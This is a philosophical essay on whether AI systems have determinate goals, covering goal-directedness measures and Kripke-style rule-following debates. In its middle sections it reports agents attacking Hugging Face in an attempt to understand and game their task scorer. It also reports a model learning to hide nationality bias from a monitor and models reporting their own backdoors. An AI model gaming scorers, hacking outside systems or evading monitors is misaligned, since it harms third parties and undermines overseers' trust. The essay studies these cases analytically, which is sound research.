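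Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The policy in Π that best predicts this also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its average score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. It would be 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, if the mouse always went towards the cheese, and 0 if it moved at random.

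MEG has some properties we would want from such a measure. It allows for mistakes, since the 80% mouse still counts as directed at the cheese to some degree. Doubling every utility or adding a constant doesn't change the score. A system always scores 0 for a utility function it can't affect.

But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. As in the reward-and-planner argument, the same behaviour fits a goal and its opposite. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give a negative score to a policy that does worse than chance. This would match our ordinary idea of a goal, but that idea comes from us, not from the mouse's behaviour.

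If researchers don't know the goal, they choose a set of candidate utility functions and take the highest goal-directedness score that any of them gets. The result depends heavily on this set. If it includes utility functions about the system's own actions, every policy without randomness can get the maximum score, because one of the candidates will reward exactly what the policy does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very insightful. If the set leaves out what the system is aiming at, the score may be misleadingly low. Describing the same outcome in finer detail can also change the score.

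The choice of situations matters just as much. In a simplified CoinRun, the agent makes a single choice between left and right and always goes right. If the coin is always on the right, "get the coin" and "go right" both score 0.69. If we put the coin on the left half the time, "go right" still scores 0.69 but "get the coin" drops to 0, even though the agent hasn't changed.

An experiment in a small grid called CliffWorld shows how the best-fitting goal can differ from the goal that produced a policy. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach a goal area while wind pushes it towards a cliff. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area from one square to four and calculated the best policy for each size. As the area grew, these policies scored lower for the true goal, because reaching a larger area is easier and so is weaker evidence of aiming for it. But when they searched over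 many utility functions, the scores stayed high, because the policies headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares alone.

If an agent's goal were whichever candidate scored highest, these agents' goal would be the nearest squares, not the whole area their reward covered. MacDermott and colleagues don't identify goals this way. They ask how far a system behaves as if it had a goal, and leave the question of which goal it has to inverse reinforcement learning. Still, their result should worry interpretationists who hope that predictive success alone will pick out the right goal.

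One of their theorems also applies to chains of causes. Suppose an agent's moves affect its reward program's output only through whether the agent touches the coin. Then the agent's MEG score for goals about touching the coin is at least as high as its score for goals about the program's output. If the program returns 10 exactly when the agent touches the coin, the scores are equal. So the more distant goal never scores higher than the nearer one, even if the distant goal is what the agent ultimately wants.

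### A fact about the system or about the model?

Rajcic and Søgaard mainly target MEG in their case against objective measurement. Some of their objections concern how we set up the calculation. For example, they replace the mouse's cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse counts as collecting black holes then depends on how we model its choices.

They also add a second mouse. If mouse A walks away from the cheese, mouse B has to decide whether A has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing. B's best move depends on A's reasoning, which may depend on B's. MEG assumes a single agent in surroundings that don't adapt to it. The known methods for handling several agents quickly become too slow as the number of possible decisions grows.

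A better method might solve some of these problems, but Rajcic and Søgaard also make a more general argument. On Dennett's view, several interpretations can be equally valid if each makes successful predictions in its own context. Someone who accepts this can't also claim to be measuring a property of the system itself, rather than its relation to a chosen model. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how AI systems behave in realistic simulations, without first assuming that the systems have goals.

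I think they are right that the score is relational, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion. A train's speed may be 100 miles an hour relative to the track and zero relative to its passengers, and both figures are facts. Similarly, once we have chosen the candidate goals, the variables and the situations, the mouse's score is fixed at 0.19.

However, relational scores can't determine *the* goal of a system unless something makes one way of setting up the calculation the right one. Lewis proposes that naturalness does this. Dennett could accept that nothing does, and that a system may have one goal under one good interpretation and a different goal under another. Some goals would then be indeterminate, but many far-fetched candidates would still be false, because they predict badly however we set up the calculation.

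### Beliefs and goals together

An interpretation has to assign beliefs as well as goals, and a change in one can offset a change in the other. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showing that we can learn a lot about an agent's beliefs if we already know its goal. In Levine's illustration, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. Researchers vary the probability of the condition and find the probability at which the agent switches treatments. Because they know how much the agent values a cure, they can then calculate how effective it believes the treatments are.

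Interpreters couldn't infer an agent's beliefs from its choices without knowing its goal. Suppose treatment A works only if a condition is present, treatment B works only if it's absent, and the agent switches from B to A when the probability of the condition reaches 60%. At least two interpretations predict this switch. The agent might care only about cures and believe that B is one and a half times as effective as A when each is given to the right patients. Or it might believe that they are equally effective but value a cure by B one and a half times as much, perhaps because B is cheaper.

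*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes how this problem arises in practice. To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Strategic deception means trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, so the label depends on what the model believes and what it wants. Smith et al. think that attributing beliefs and goals to current language models is difficult at best, and that at worst the facts about what a model believes and wants may be underdetermined.

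For example, a model that makes a false statement may be lying, or it may be honest but mistaken. If the model contradicts the statement elsewhere, that doesn't prove it lied. Smith and colleagues found that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so the model may be sincere both times. The principle of charity doesn't help much, because the more true beliefs we attribute to the model, the more of its false statements we have to count as lies.

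In other cases, it is unclear whether the model has a plan at all. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for another copy of the model, which made the decisions. The training rewarded bias against some nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may just have picked up a habit of writing that way. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, that is some evidence that it has only learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, researchers can change what they tell a language model and see whether its behaviour changes as the supposed plan would require.

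### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents were looking for ways to cheat. They might have wanted the answers to their tasks, or to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

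The investigators had the agents' written reasoning, and they used other AI agents to label the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other attempts, so at least 86 showed both. When the labellers had to choose a primary motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%.

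The agents' beliefs support the same conclusion. They already had a way to produce the required answers, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. METR understands that OpenAI had not included this check. An agent that believed a correct answer could still fail had good reason to learn about the scorer and less reason to steal an answer. The interpretation explains the agents' behaviour by attributing to them a sensible goal and a false belief.

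The percentages are less reliable. METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart, agents may have wanted the records for other reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting. Some also took risks with their own tasks to help the others, which is hard to explain if each agent wanted only to pass.

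Levine describes the incident differently: the agents adopted the goal of hacking the site, and another AI agent supplied it. In METR's sample, the labellers found an assignment from another agent, or a division of labour, among the reasons of 25 of the 100. The two descriptions needn't conflict, since an agent could have adopted the attack as a means of learning about the scorer. One could test this by giving similar agents an answer they knew the scorer would accept. If they wanted to learn about the scorer only to pass, they should then lose interest in it.

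### A model that plays characters

Some people would object to looking for a goal in the model itself. A language model can play an honest assistant in one conversation and a swindler in the next, so it may have no single goal, and only its characters have goals. Smith and colleagues describe a practical version of this difficulty. Most language models play a helpful and honest assistant by default, which has made it hard to get examples of deception, so researchers often put the model in a fictional situation that encourages it to deceive. It's then unclear whether the model is trying to mislead anyone or is following an instruction to play someone who would.

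We can usually tell a human actor's goals from his character's. An actor who plays Iago doesn't want to ruin Othello, and we know this partly from what he does after the play. A language model has no obvious equivalent of offstage behavior, because the helpful assistant is also a character that its developers trained it to play.

An interpretationist can accept much of this and interpret each run of the model separately. The Hugging Face incident gives some support to this approach. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, a single internal OpenAI model was the main one involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. So the labellers attributed different primary motives to agents that mostly ran on the same network. We can explain the differences by what each agent had read and what had happened in its run, without attributing any one of these motives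 to the network as a whole.

These goals can still lead to harm, since a character with access to real computers can do real damage. But a goal may belong to something that lasts for only one run. It may also be incomplete, just as Hamlet has no definite shoe size in Shakespeare's play. Suppose a user asks a model to play a dishonest salesman, and the scene doesn't show whether he wants money or admiration. If we continue the scene ten times with random sampling, he may take the money in six continuations and the admiration in four. At the point where the continuations diverge, there may be no fact about which he wants.

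## What do non-reductive accounts say instead?

Dispositions, mechanisms, training histories and interpretations all narrow down what a system might be aiming at. But to choose between the remaining candidates, we kept having to say which responses were mistakes or what a part was supposed to do, and a reductive account has to explain those notions without relying on them. Some philosophers conclude that content can't be explained in other terms, though they agree on little else. Paul Boghossian, John McDowell, Crispin Wright and Hannah Ginsborg each offer Maya a different answer to the sceptic, which sets a different standard for a machine.

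### Content as a basic fact

In his 1989 paper, Boghossian defended what he called robust realism. On this view, judgements about content state facts that can't be restated in other terms and don't depend on what anyone judges about them. He reached this position by arguing that the alternatives fail.

One alternative holds that sentences about meaning do some job other than stating facts, as "Let's write a fugue!" expresses a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same example to object to this view. Glenn uses the sentence correctly if he plans to write a fugue. But the sceptic can propose instead that he uses it correctly if he plans to write a fugue before a certain date, or a novel from that date on. If some fact about Glenn or his community rules out the sceptic's condition, there are facts about meaning after all. If nothing rules it out, the sentence has no definite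 job. So the attempt to do without facts about meaning seems to rely on them.

Boghossian thinks Kripke's argument shows at most that facts about content are irreducible. To conclude there are no such facts, Kripke would also need either a reason to think that only naturalistic facts are real or an argument that irreducible content is impossible. Boghossian finds neither in Kripke's book. Kripke does complain that a basic state of meaning addition would be mysterious, partly because Maya knows what she means without a special feeling to recognise it by. Boghossian responds with the example of a drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit. People know immediately which animal they are seeing, although the quality of the visual experience stays the same when they switch. A state of mind can therefore be open to introspection without a feeling of its own.

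His answer to quaddition is that "+" gets its meaning from Maya's thoughts and intentions about addition. He doesn't posit a basic fact for every word, because what speakers think and intend can explain what their words mean. But at some point we have to accept the content of thoughts without explaining it.

On this view, an AI system would need a state with the right content to have a determinate goal. Boghossian offers no test for that, but he doesn't exclude machines. His view even weakens the common argument that a language model can't mean anything because it only multiplies matrices. If content is irreducible, a complete description of Maya's neurons wouldn't include it either. But by the same reasoning, no one can prove that a model has a certain goal by deducing it from the weights.

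The philosopher Tyler Burge has a related view that may suit agents without language better. As Reiland describes it, representation is a basic notion in psychology, and some of our capacities to represent things are innate. Our minds represent bodies, rather than some quus-like variant, because evolution selected them to do so. A network has no such evolved capacities. Someone could argue that training plays the same role as evolution, but then we would again have to say whether training selected for coins or for whatever always appeared with them.

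### Irreducible but not independent

Content can be irreducible and still depend on physical facts. One set of facts *supervenes* on another if there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. If content supervenes on physical facts, two physically identical systems in identical surroundings could not differ in content. Similarly, two prints of a photograph that match dot for dot can't differ in how flattering they are, yet nobody can define "flattering" by listing arrangements of dots.

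Reduction requires more than this. *Rule-Following and the Irreducibility of Intentional States* adopts the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's account, on which reducing a mental property requires defining it functionally in terms of lower-level properties. The paper uses Kripke's point about normativity to argue that states with content have no such definitions. This conclusion is compatible with supervenience, because the lack of a definition doesn't imply that systems with the same lower-level properties can differ in content. The argument is less persuasive for goals, because the normativity condition applies less well to them.

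Supervenience leaves open which surroundings matter. The two CoinRun teams ended up with identical networks after rewarding their agents for different things. If an agent's surroundings include its past, these agents have different surroundings and may have different goals, but if only the present counts, they must have the same goal.

Some non-reductionists reject supervenience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian argued in 2015 that if meaning is determinate, the finitude problem shows that it can't supervene on non-semantic facts, and Anandi Hattiangadi argued in 2024 that content doesn't supervene on the physical. The argument from finitude is attractive because nothing physical about Maya seems to determine whether she means addition or a function that differs from it only for numbers nobody could reach. If she means addition anyway, perhaps an exact duplicate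 of her could have meant the other function.

That last step is doubtful. Maya's physical state might guarantee that she means addition even if nobody could work this out from a physical description. Such a guarantee would be hard to explain, but it is also hard to accept that, without one, two copies of a model running on identical machines in identical settings could have different goals and no possible test would reveal it. The encyclopedia entry notes that non-reductionism doesn't require denying supervenience, and there seems to be little reason to deny it for AI systems.

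Supervenience doesn't explain how irreducible content can cause anything, which Boghossian considers the most serious problem for his view. Neil reaches for his glass partly because he believes there is wine in it, so the content of his belief seems to help cause the movement. But the movement presumably has a complete physical explanation too, and it is unclear how irreducible content could make a difference without leaving a gap in that explanation. The problem is especially plain for a trained agent, because engineers can calculate its every move from its weights and inputs without referring to a goal.

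### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

When Maya explained "plus" by describing how she counts heaps of marbles, the sceptic reinterpreted "count". McDowell thinks she should never have accepted that her understanding needed an interpretation.

McDowell relies on section 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations*. Wittgenstein first states the paradox that no rule could determine what to do, because any action can be made to accord with the rule on some interpretation. He then says the paradox rests on a misunderstanding, because there is a way of grasping a rule that is *not* an interpretation. This grasp shows in what we call obeying the rule or going against it in particular cases. Kripke built his argument on the paradox, but McDowell thinks Wittgenstein was telling us how to avoid it.

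When a friend asks Maya to shut the door, she ordinarily hears a request to shut the door, rather than a noise for which she then chooses a meaning. She might have to interpret an ambiguous sign or a badly written note, but those are special cases. The misunderstanding is to think of whatever is in her mind as if it were a mark on paper, which can't sort answers into right and wrong until somebody interprets it. If that were so, each interpretation would be another mark in need of interpretation.

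On this view, Maya learned to add, and she shows her grasp of the rule by answering 125. Her use of "+" doesn't rest on anything neutral between addition and quaddition. If the sceptic asks for a deeper fact, described without notions like "correct", McDowell replies that there is no reason to expect one. Critics regard this as a refusal to answer.

Even someone who accepts this may wonder how the rule guides Maya. Following a rule might mean recognising that the circumstances call for it and acting accordingly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule-Following without Reasons* (Wright, 2007) argues that, in the most basic uses of language, this would require people to have concepts before they had any words. Wright thinks Wittgenstein showed that to be a mistake, so he concluded that in such cases "we do not really follow—are not really guided by—anything".

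Alexander Miller defends a view like McDowell's against this conclusion. He argues that training in a practice enables people to apply a rule without a further inference. Reiland finds this unsatisfactory, because when we apply a rule like the one about answering emails, we take the rule and the email's arrival to support our conclusion. A merely causal transition, however well trained, seems to leave out this support.

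On McDowell's view, a language model would presumably need to undergo a change like the one he describes in children learning their first language. Their dealings with language stop being blind responses to stimuli, and they come to hear what people say as expressing thoughts. Thornton (2021), in *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?*, points out that a non-reductionist has trouble describing the stages of this change, because a complete list of steps from blind responses to understanding would threaten to become the reduction that McDowell rejects. Instead of listing steps, McDowell borrows Wittgenstein's phrase "light dawns gradually over the whole".

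By the same reasoning, we shouldn't expect McDowell's view to give engineers a list of steps for turning a model that merely responds to words into one that understands them. The lack of such a list isn't an argument that the change is impossible. Miller's version may appear more restrictive, because he says that what people intend depends partly on their being human. Facts of nature practically guarantee that ordinary training will succeed with humans. Nothing guarantees this for a network, and the small Qwen model, for example, failed just past its training range. But Miller's remark about humans doesn't settle what we should say about a network that did go on as we do.

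McDowell also holds that correctness requires a communal practice, which might seem to rule out correctness for a machine that doesn't take part in one. Boghossian asks what justifies this requirement. If correctness *consisted in* agreement with other people, it would be easy to explain why a community is necessary, but McDowell rejects that explanation and Boghossian finds no alternative.

### Does judging make it so?

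Wright's earlier proposal starts from a puzzle about how people know their own intentions. They usually know what they intend without observing themselves or working it out. Yet an intention resembles a disposition, because whether someone had it depends partly on what they do in situations they haven't yet considered.

Wright suggests that her judgement doesn't discover an independent fact. Under the right conditions, it determines the fact. For a person *S* and a possible intention *P*, the proposal is:

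If conditions *C* hold, then *S* judges that she intends *P* if and only if she intends *P*.

A statement of this form could be true for two reasons. People in conditions *C* might be very good at detecting their intentions, as someone with a ruler and good light is at detecting lengths. Or having the intention might consist in being disposed to judge, in those conditions, that one has it. Wright calls facts of the second kind judgement-dependent. Facts about what is fashionable are a plausible example, since it is hard to see how the best-placed judges could all be wrong about them. Philosophers usually take facts about shape to be judgement-independent.

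The conditions need a substantial description, because if *C* meant "whatever conditions make *S* infallible", the schema would be true of everything. We must also be able to tell whether *C* holds without already knowing what *S* intends. For example, the conditions might require her to be attentive and not to be deceiving herself, provided we can explain self-deception independently.

Maya then answers the sceptic that she clear-headedly judges that she meant addition, and that this judgment settles the question unless there are special reasons for doubt. She doesn't need to infer what she meant from her past answers, which also fit quaddition.

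Boghossian objects that the proposal can't explain content in general. Maya's judgement can settle that she meant addition only if it is already about addition. If its content depended on a further judgement, and so on, we would never reach a judgement that already had content. The objection seems decisive against judgement-dependence as a complete theory of content. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Wright's account as an account of intention that takes the notion of judgement as primitive. The objection doesn't apply to that more modest claim, which is also more useful for explaining goals, because if a system already has determinate judgements, some of them might make its intentions determinate.

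A machine would therefore have to make stable judgements in suitable conditions, not just produce sentences in the first person. In the earlier example of a language model playing a dishonest salesman, the scene didn't show whether he wanted money or admiration. Asking him could settle this if he always gave the same answer. If his answer changed from sample to sample, there would be no single judgement for his intention to depend on.

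### What models can report about themselves

Experiments can test whether what a model says about itself is accurate, which is the least we would expect if its statements had any authority, but they can't show directly that its judgements constitute its intentions.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, fine-tuned language models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky economic options or writing computer code with security flaws. The examples never described the behaviour. The researchers then asked the models about themselves, without showing them any of their own output. One answer, from a model trained to write flawed code, was "The code I write is insecure." Some models could also report that they had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, although by default they couldn't output the trigger itself.

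These models couldn't have inferred their answers from the conversation, so in one respect they were like Maya. But their answers look like good detection, because the tendency to write insecure code existed whether or not anyone asked about it, and the researchers could check it by reading the code. Knowing that one writes insecure code is also different from intending to write it.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing reports of intention. In the main experiments, Lindsey found the pattern of activity that represents a concept in a model, added that pattern while the model was running, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the most successful models tested, detected and identified the concept about 20% of the time at the best settings.

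In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the word's concept into the model's earlier activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as intentional, and it sometimes invented a reason for it.

So the model's answer depended on what had happened inside it, not just on the text. But this again suggests that the model was detecting its states, and that researchers can mislead it about them. A defender of Wright could fairly exclude such tampering from conditions *C*. The low success rate is harder to dismiss, although noticing an artificial change in one's own activity may be much harder than knowing what one intends. The models in both experiments have since been replaced, and newer ones may do better.

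A further obstacle is that we treat conflicts between statements and actions differently for people and models. If Maya puts salt in her tea and says she meant to add sugar, we normally believe her and call the salt a mistake. When Qwen3-32B wrote out one procedure and gave an answer that didn't come from it, nobody concluded that it had meant to follow that procedure and made a mistake. Researchers treat such statements as evidence about a model and reject them if other evidence is better, so the statements don't have the authority that Wright gives to people.

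Written plans may deserve more trust than reports about hidden states. An agent that writes "first I will find out how the scorer works" has this sentence in its input at every later step, so writing it helps to make the agent pursue that aim. People, too, often come to intend something by deciding to do it. The link between the agent's plan and its later aims is causal and sometimes fails, so it doesn't establish judgement-dependence. But it gives us more reason to trust what an agent says it is doing than what it says its training made it want.

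### A sense of how to go on

A child has learned to count in twos by copying other people. After "40", she says "42". If someone suggests she should have said "43", she is surprised and insists that 42 comes next, but can't say why. She may not even understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?"

Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, uses this child to question Kripke's assumption that Maya can claim she *ought* to answer 125 only if she first establishes that she meant addition. Ginsborg thinks Maya can make the claim without establishing this, because 125 is the appropriate way to go on from her earlier answers, just as 42 is for the child. She calls this kind of appropriateness primitive normativity because it doesn't depend on recognising a rule.

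Ginsborg contrasts the child with a parrot trained to say "green" when it sees green things. Even if every object in its training was opaque and inedible, the parrot will say "green" when it sees a translucent green cup or a green apple, because it has an innate tendency to generalise in this way. Children have such tendencies too, and the child says "42" because of them, not because of her sense that it is appropriate. But unlike the parrot, she takes what she says to fit what came before.

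On Ginsborg's account, Maya means addition by "+" if she is disposed to answer with the sum and, in doing so, to regard each answer as appropriate given her earlier use of the sign. If she says "115" because she forgot to carry, or says "5", she has failed to give the answer she was disposed to regard as appropriate, so we can call her answer a mistake.

Ginsborg's account is only partly non-reductive. She explains meaning by something more basic, a disposition combined with an attitude, which McDowell thinks is impossible. But she doesn't explain the attitude in purely naturalistic terms. Taking an answer to be appropriate isn't just feeling pleased about it or expecting praise.

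The account includes a disposition, so it inherits the problems of dispositions. Smith, who always forgets to carry, presumably regards her answers as appropriate, so on this account too she seems to mean addition without carrying. Ginsborg assumes in this paper that dispositionalists can solve the problems of finitude and error, and defends the assumption elsewhere. Reiland adds the case of a man who sees what he takes to be a table and calls it an artwork to deceive someone. He isn't disposed to regard calling it an artwork as appropriate, yet he must be using "artwork" with its usual meaning, or the lie wouldn't work.

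Thornton argues that Ginsborg also faces a dilemma about the attitude itself. If the child has no conception of what she is doing, it is hard to see how she follows a norm rather than merely conforming to one. If she has a limited conception, which she could express with examples ("like this, and this"), the sceptic can reinterpret them. Ginsborg would reply that the child never gave herself a rule to "go on appropriately", so there is no earlier meaning of "appropriate" for the sceptic to question. That blocks one version of the challenge, but we may still ask what makes the child's attitude one of taking 42 to be appropriate and not something slightly different. *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* concludes that there is no reason to prefer Ginsborg's view to non-reductionism like McDowell's.

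Ginsborg's requirement for machines is the most specific of the four. A system that merely produces the right responses is like the parrot, however accurate it is. Finding a representation of the rule inside the system would not show that it follows the rule either. Ginsborg allows that such a mechanism may explain why the child says "42", but the child has no access to it, so it can't be her reason for thinking that 42 is appropriate. The network that adds on a circle would therefore not count as following the addition rule just because its mechanism carries out addition.

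Ginsborg's account doesn't exclude machines in principle, since she doesn't say that only living things can have the attitude. But it is hard to know what would be evidence that a machine has it. We recognise it in the child by her surprise and her insistence. A chat model can also insist that 42 comes next, but it has learned from text in which people insist on such things, so it might do the same whether or not it had any sense of what was appropriate. A high probability for "42" isn't enough either, because a parrot can be strongly disposed to say "green" without that sense.

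A network could also generalise in ways that no person would, because it has no shared human nature to constrain it. Ginsborg thinks that people can come to mean quaddition only by explicitly deciding to, because they don't naturally generalise like that. If a child did continue with "43" and felt just as sure of it, she would say that the child was wrong, and that our intuition in favour of 42 needs no neutral principle to support it. Suppose a network learned to answer 5 for every sum beyond its training range and really took those answers to be appropriate. On her account, it would mean something like quaddition, and 5 would be correct by its own standard, even though it ought, in her primitive sense, to have given the sum.

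## Do non-reductive accounts refuse to explain?

Every non-reductive account stops explaining somewhere. Boghossian stops at the content of thoughts, Wright at judgement, and Ginsborg at the child's sense that 42 is the appropriate thing to say. McDowell stops earliest, by rejecting the sceptic's question. Whether this avoids the problem depends on what someone who rejects reduction still has to explain.

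### Quietism

Quietism is the view that philosophy should dissolve the demand for an explanation of what content consists in rather than try to meet it. The idea comes from Wittgenstein, but appealing to him doesn't settle much here. Finkelstein (2006) observes in *Wittgensteinian Quietism* that people have taken Wittgenstein's remarks on rules to support a range of incompatible positions.

Wright reconstructs Wittgenstein's reasoning as a response to a dilemma about what makes the answer to a sum correct. If the answer is correct because everyone agrees on it, a whole community could never be wrong, yet we sometimes discover that everyone was mistaken. If the rule settles the answer whatever anyone thinks, like rails that already run on to infinity, it is hard to see what fixed the answer in advance or how we manage to follow the rule. Wittgenstein rejected both answers and put nothing in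 their place. He thought we look for an explanation where we ought simply to say "this language-game is played". We already distinguish between what everyone says and what is correct, and he thought this distinction needs no theory to support it.

Wright finds an argument for this by comparing two rules. In chess, a player may castle if the king and rook haven't moved, the squares between them are empty, and so on. A player who knows this rule looks at the board, sees that the conditions are met and concludes that she may castle. Her knowledge of the rule is separate from her knowledge of the board, so we can ask where each comes from. A similar rule for "red" would have to be "if a thing is such-and-such, call it red", and we can only replace "such-and-such" with "red". A speaker who relied on this rule would already need the concept of red, but for Wittgenstein, having that concept *is*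 being able to use the word. In such basic cases there is no separate knowledge of what the rule requires, so it is a mistake to ask what kind of fact such knowledge would be about.

The argument assumes that language makes most thought possible rather than merely expressing it. Wright admits that many philosophers of mind no longer accept this. Because of this assumption, the argument doesn't extend to AI systems that lack language, such as the CoinRun agent. It gives us no reason to stop asking what that agent's goal consists in.

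A non-reductionist need not be a quietist. Non-reductionists say that we can't restate facts about content in other terms, and quietists add that there is nothing further to explain. In an influential line of thought that Sultanescu (2019) describes, we can't say what it is to use words meaningfully without presupposing meaning, so there is no general explanation of it to give. This doesn't follow. Nobody can define money in the vocabulary of physics, but economists can explain why a currency collapses and what has to be in place before anything can serve as money.

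Several non-reductionists do try to explain more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Child wants a version that says something informative about meaning, and Wright warns against giving up too soon on questions about what things consist in. Ginsborg accepts that everyone must become a quietist at some point, but she would do so about our basic human sense of how to go on, not about meaning and rules.

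### Is an irreducible state mysterious?

Kripke allowed that treating meaning addition as a primitive state "may in a sense be irrefutable", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. But he called this move desperate because it leaves the nature of the state completely mysterious.

If "mysterious" means only that we can't describe the state in other terms, Kripke is restating the non-reductionist's view. Money has no physical definition either, and that doesn't make it mysterious. A critic could fairly answer that we explain money by what people believe and intend, whereas content is supposed to be basic. But every explanation has to take something as basic, and the critic needs a reason why content can't be. The philosopher Colin McGinn, like Boghossian, thought Kripke had given no such reason, and pointed out that Kripke accepted a non-reductionist view of meaning in other work.

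So this form of the objection fails, because it rests on a preference for reductive explanation that the non-reductionist doesn't share. A better objection would have to identify something specific that the primitive state leaves unexplained.

### How one state could settle endless cases

In 1984 Wright identified a puzzle about meaning. Maya knows what she means by "+" without having to work it out. Yet her meaning is "infinitely fecund", because it settles what she should say in endless situations she has never considered. How could a finite person be in such a state, and how could she know about it so easily?

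One reply is that settling new cases is simply part of being a rule. Asking how the rule for addition settles a sum that nobody has done is like asking what settles the shape of a triangle, which has its shape just by being the figure it is. McDowell says much the same about intentions. Wright answers that he can create a triangle by drawing one, but it is much less clear how anyone creates something that contains instructions for cases they never thought about. Everything Maya says or does to specify her rule also fits other rules. The triangle comparison shows what addition requires, but it doesn't explain what makes addition the function Maya means.

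McDowell (1984), in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, gives a fuller reply, which explains why the question seems so pressing. If understanding a rule always meant interpreting it, only a final interpretation that couldn't itself be interpreted would stop the regress. Wittgenstein mocked this idea by comparing it to a machine so rigid that it could never slip. McDowell instead rejects the assumption that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. A walker who comes to a signpost normally goes the way it points, as she has learned to do, without interpreting it. Because there is a custom of using signposts, her response is more than a reflex, and she can go the right way or the wrong way.

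This says something about what Maya's understanding depends on, so it isn't a refusal to explain. But McDowell himself calls the appeal to custom "only a programme for a solution" until someone says more about how it works. Marie McGinn asks whether his reading brings back a form of the platonism that Wittgenstein attacked, with its image of rails running to infinity. *Rails Invisibly Laid to Infinity* (2022) makes the opposite objection, that his position is unacceptably idealist in the role it gives us.

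The philosopher Barry Stroud defends the quietist more directly by arguing that nobody could meet the sceptic's demand. He takes the sceptic to want facts we could recognise before we had any language, and rules for what it is correct to say given those facts. We would need these rules to acquire language, but we couldn't understand them without already having one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the sceptic can ask for less. The extensionality condition is enough to raise the question of what makes 125, and not 5, correct by Maya's standard, and an answer needn't instruct her. Stroud and McDowell therefore give us good reason to stop looking for an inner instruction, but they don't show that this simpler question is confused.

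Boghossian is sympathetic to the idea that content is irreducible, but he later argued that irreducible content doesn't explain how a rule guides anyone, because it doesn't stop the regress of inferences in the email example. If Reiland is right that representing something doesn't require guidance, this problem needn't arise for an agent's goal. We would still want to know how a finite system came to have a goal that covers endless cases.

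Non-reductionists have trouble explaining how anyone acquires a concept, but so do some reductionists. Thornton sets out an argument by Jerry Fodor:

1. Learning a concept is a rational process, unlike getting one from a pill or a blow to the head.
2. The only plausible process of this kind is forming a hypothesis and testing it.
3. To learn the concept *green*, a child would have to test the hypothesis that it applies to green things, and she can't entertain that hypothesis without already having the concept.
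4. So nobody can learn a concept.

McDowell says little about how children learn when he remarks that light dawns gradually, but he at least allows that they do. Thornton suggests that the limited conception in Ginsborg's case, which a child expresses with examples, could be an intermediate stage. The aim is to describe how learning could begin, not to answer the sceptic.

It is therefore reasonable to ask how a finite creature comes to mean something. Boghossian treats facts about meaning as basic, which doesn't explain this. McDowell explains part of it by appealing to training and custom.

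### What happens with a new kind of system

If we accept that Maya means addition without asking for a deeper explanation, we still need to be able to tell that she does. With people, we usually can. A teacher watches a child do some sums, decides that she can add, and from then on treats her wrong answers as mistakes. As Kripke described the practice, we say that someone means addition if their answers agree with ours often enough, especially in easy cases, and if we can usually see how they went wrong when their answers differ.

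Qwen3-32B got most of its short sums right, so it seems to be adding. But its written working often didn't lead to its answers, and a teacher who saw this in a pupil's work would suspect copying. The model could be adding badly, or doing something else that often gives the same result. The quietist tells us to look at our practice, but our practice developed around people, in whom right answers usually go together with working that leads to them, and the two didn't reliably go together here.

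Philosophers don't agree about such systems either. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that language models' internal states and outputs can be about the world independently of anyone's interpretation. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends its title claim and rejects the suggestion that a model's deference to human usage could substitute for a speaker's intentions. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, remarks that theories built around human speakers often seem ill-suited to systems that write fluently without a human's mental architecture. A survey by Millière (2026) traces the wider disputes about language models to deep disagreements over the nature of language and cognition.

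A quietist might say that if our practice hasn't settled whether Qwen3-32B means addition, there is nothing to know yet. But suppose everyone later agrees that the model did mean addition. If their agreement makes this true, a change in how people talk has changed what the model meant, without any change in the model. Wittgenstein denied that agreement makes an answer correct, so a quietist who follows him can't easily accept this. If their agreement doesn't make it true, the quietist has given us no way to find out whether there is a fact about what the model means now.

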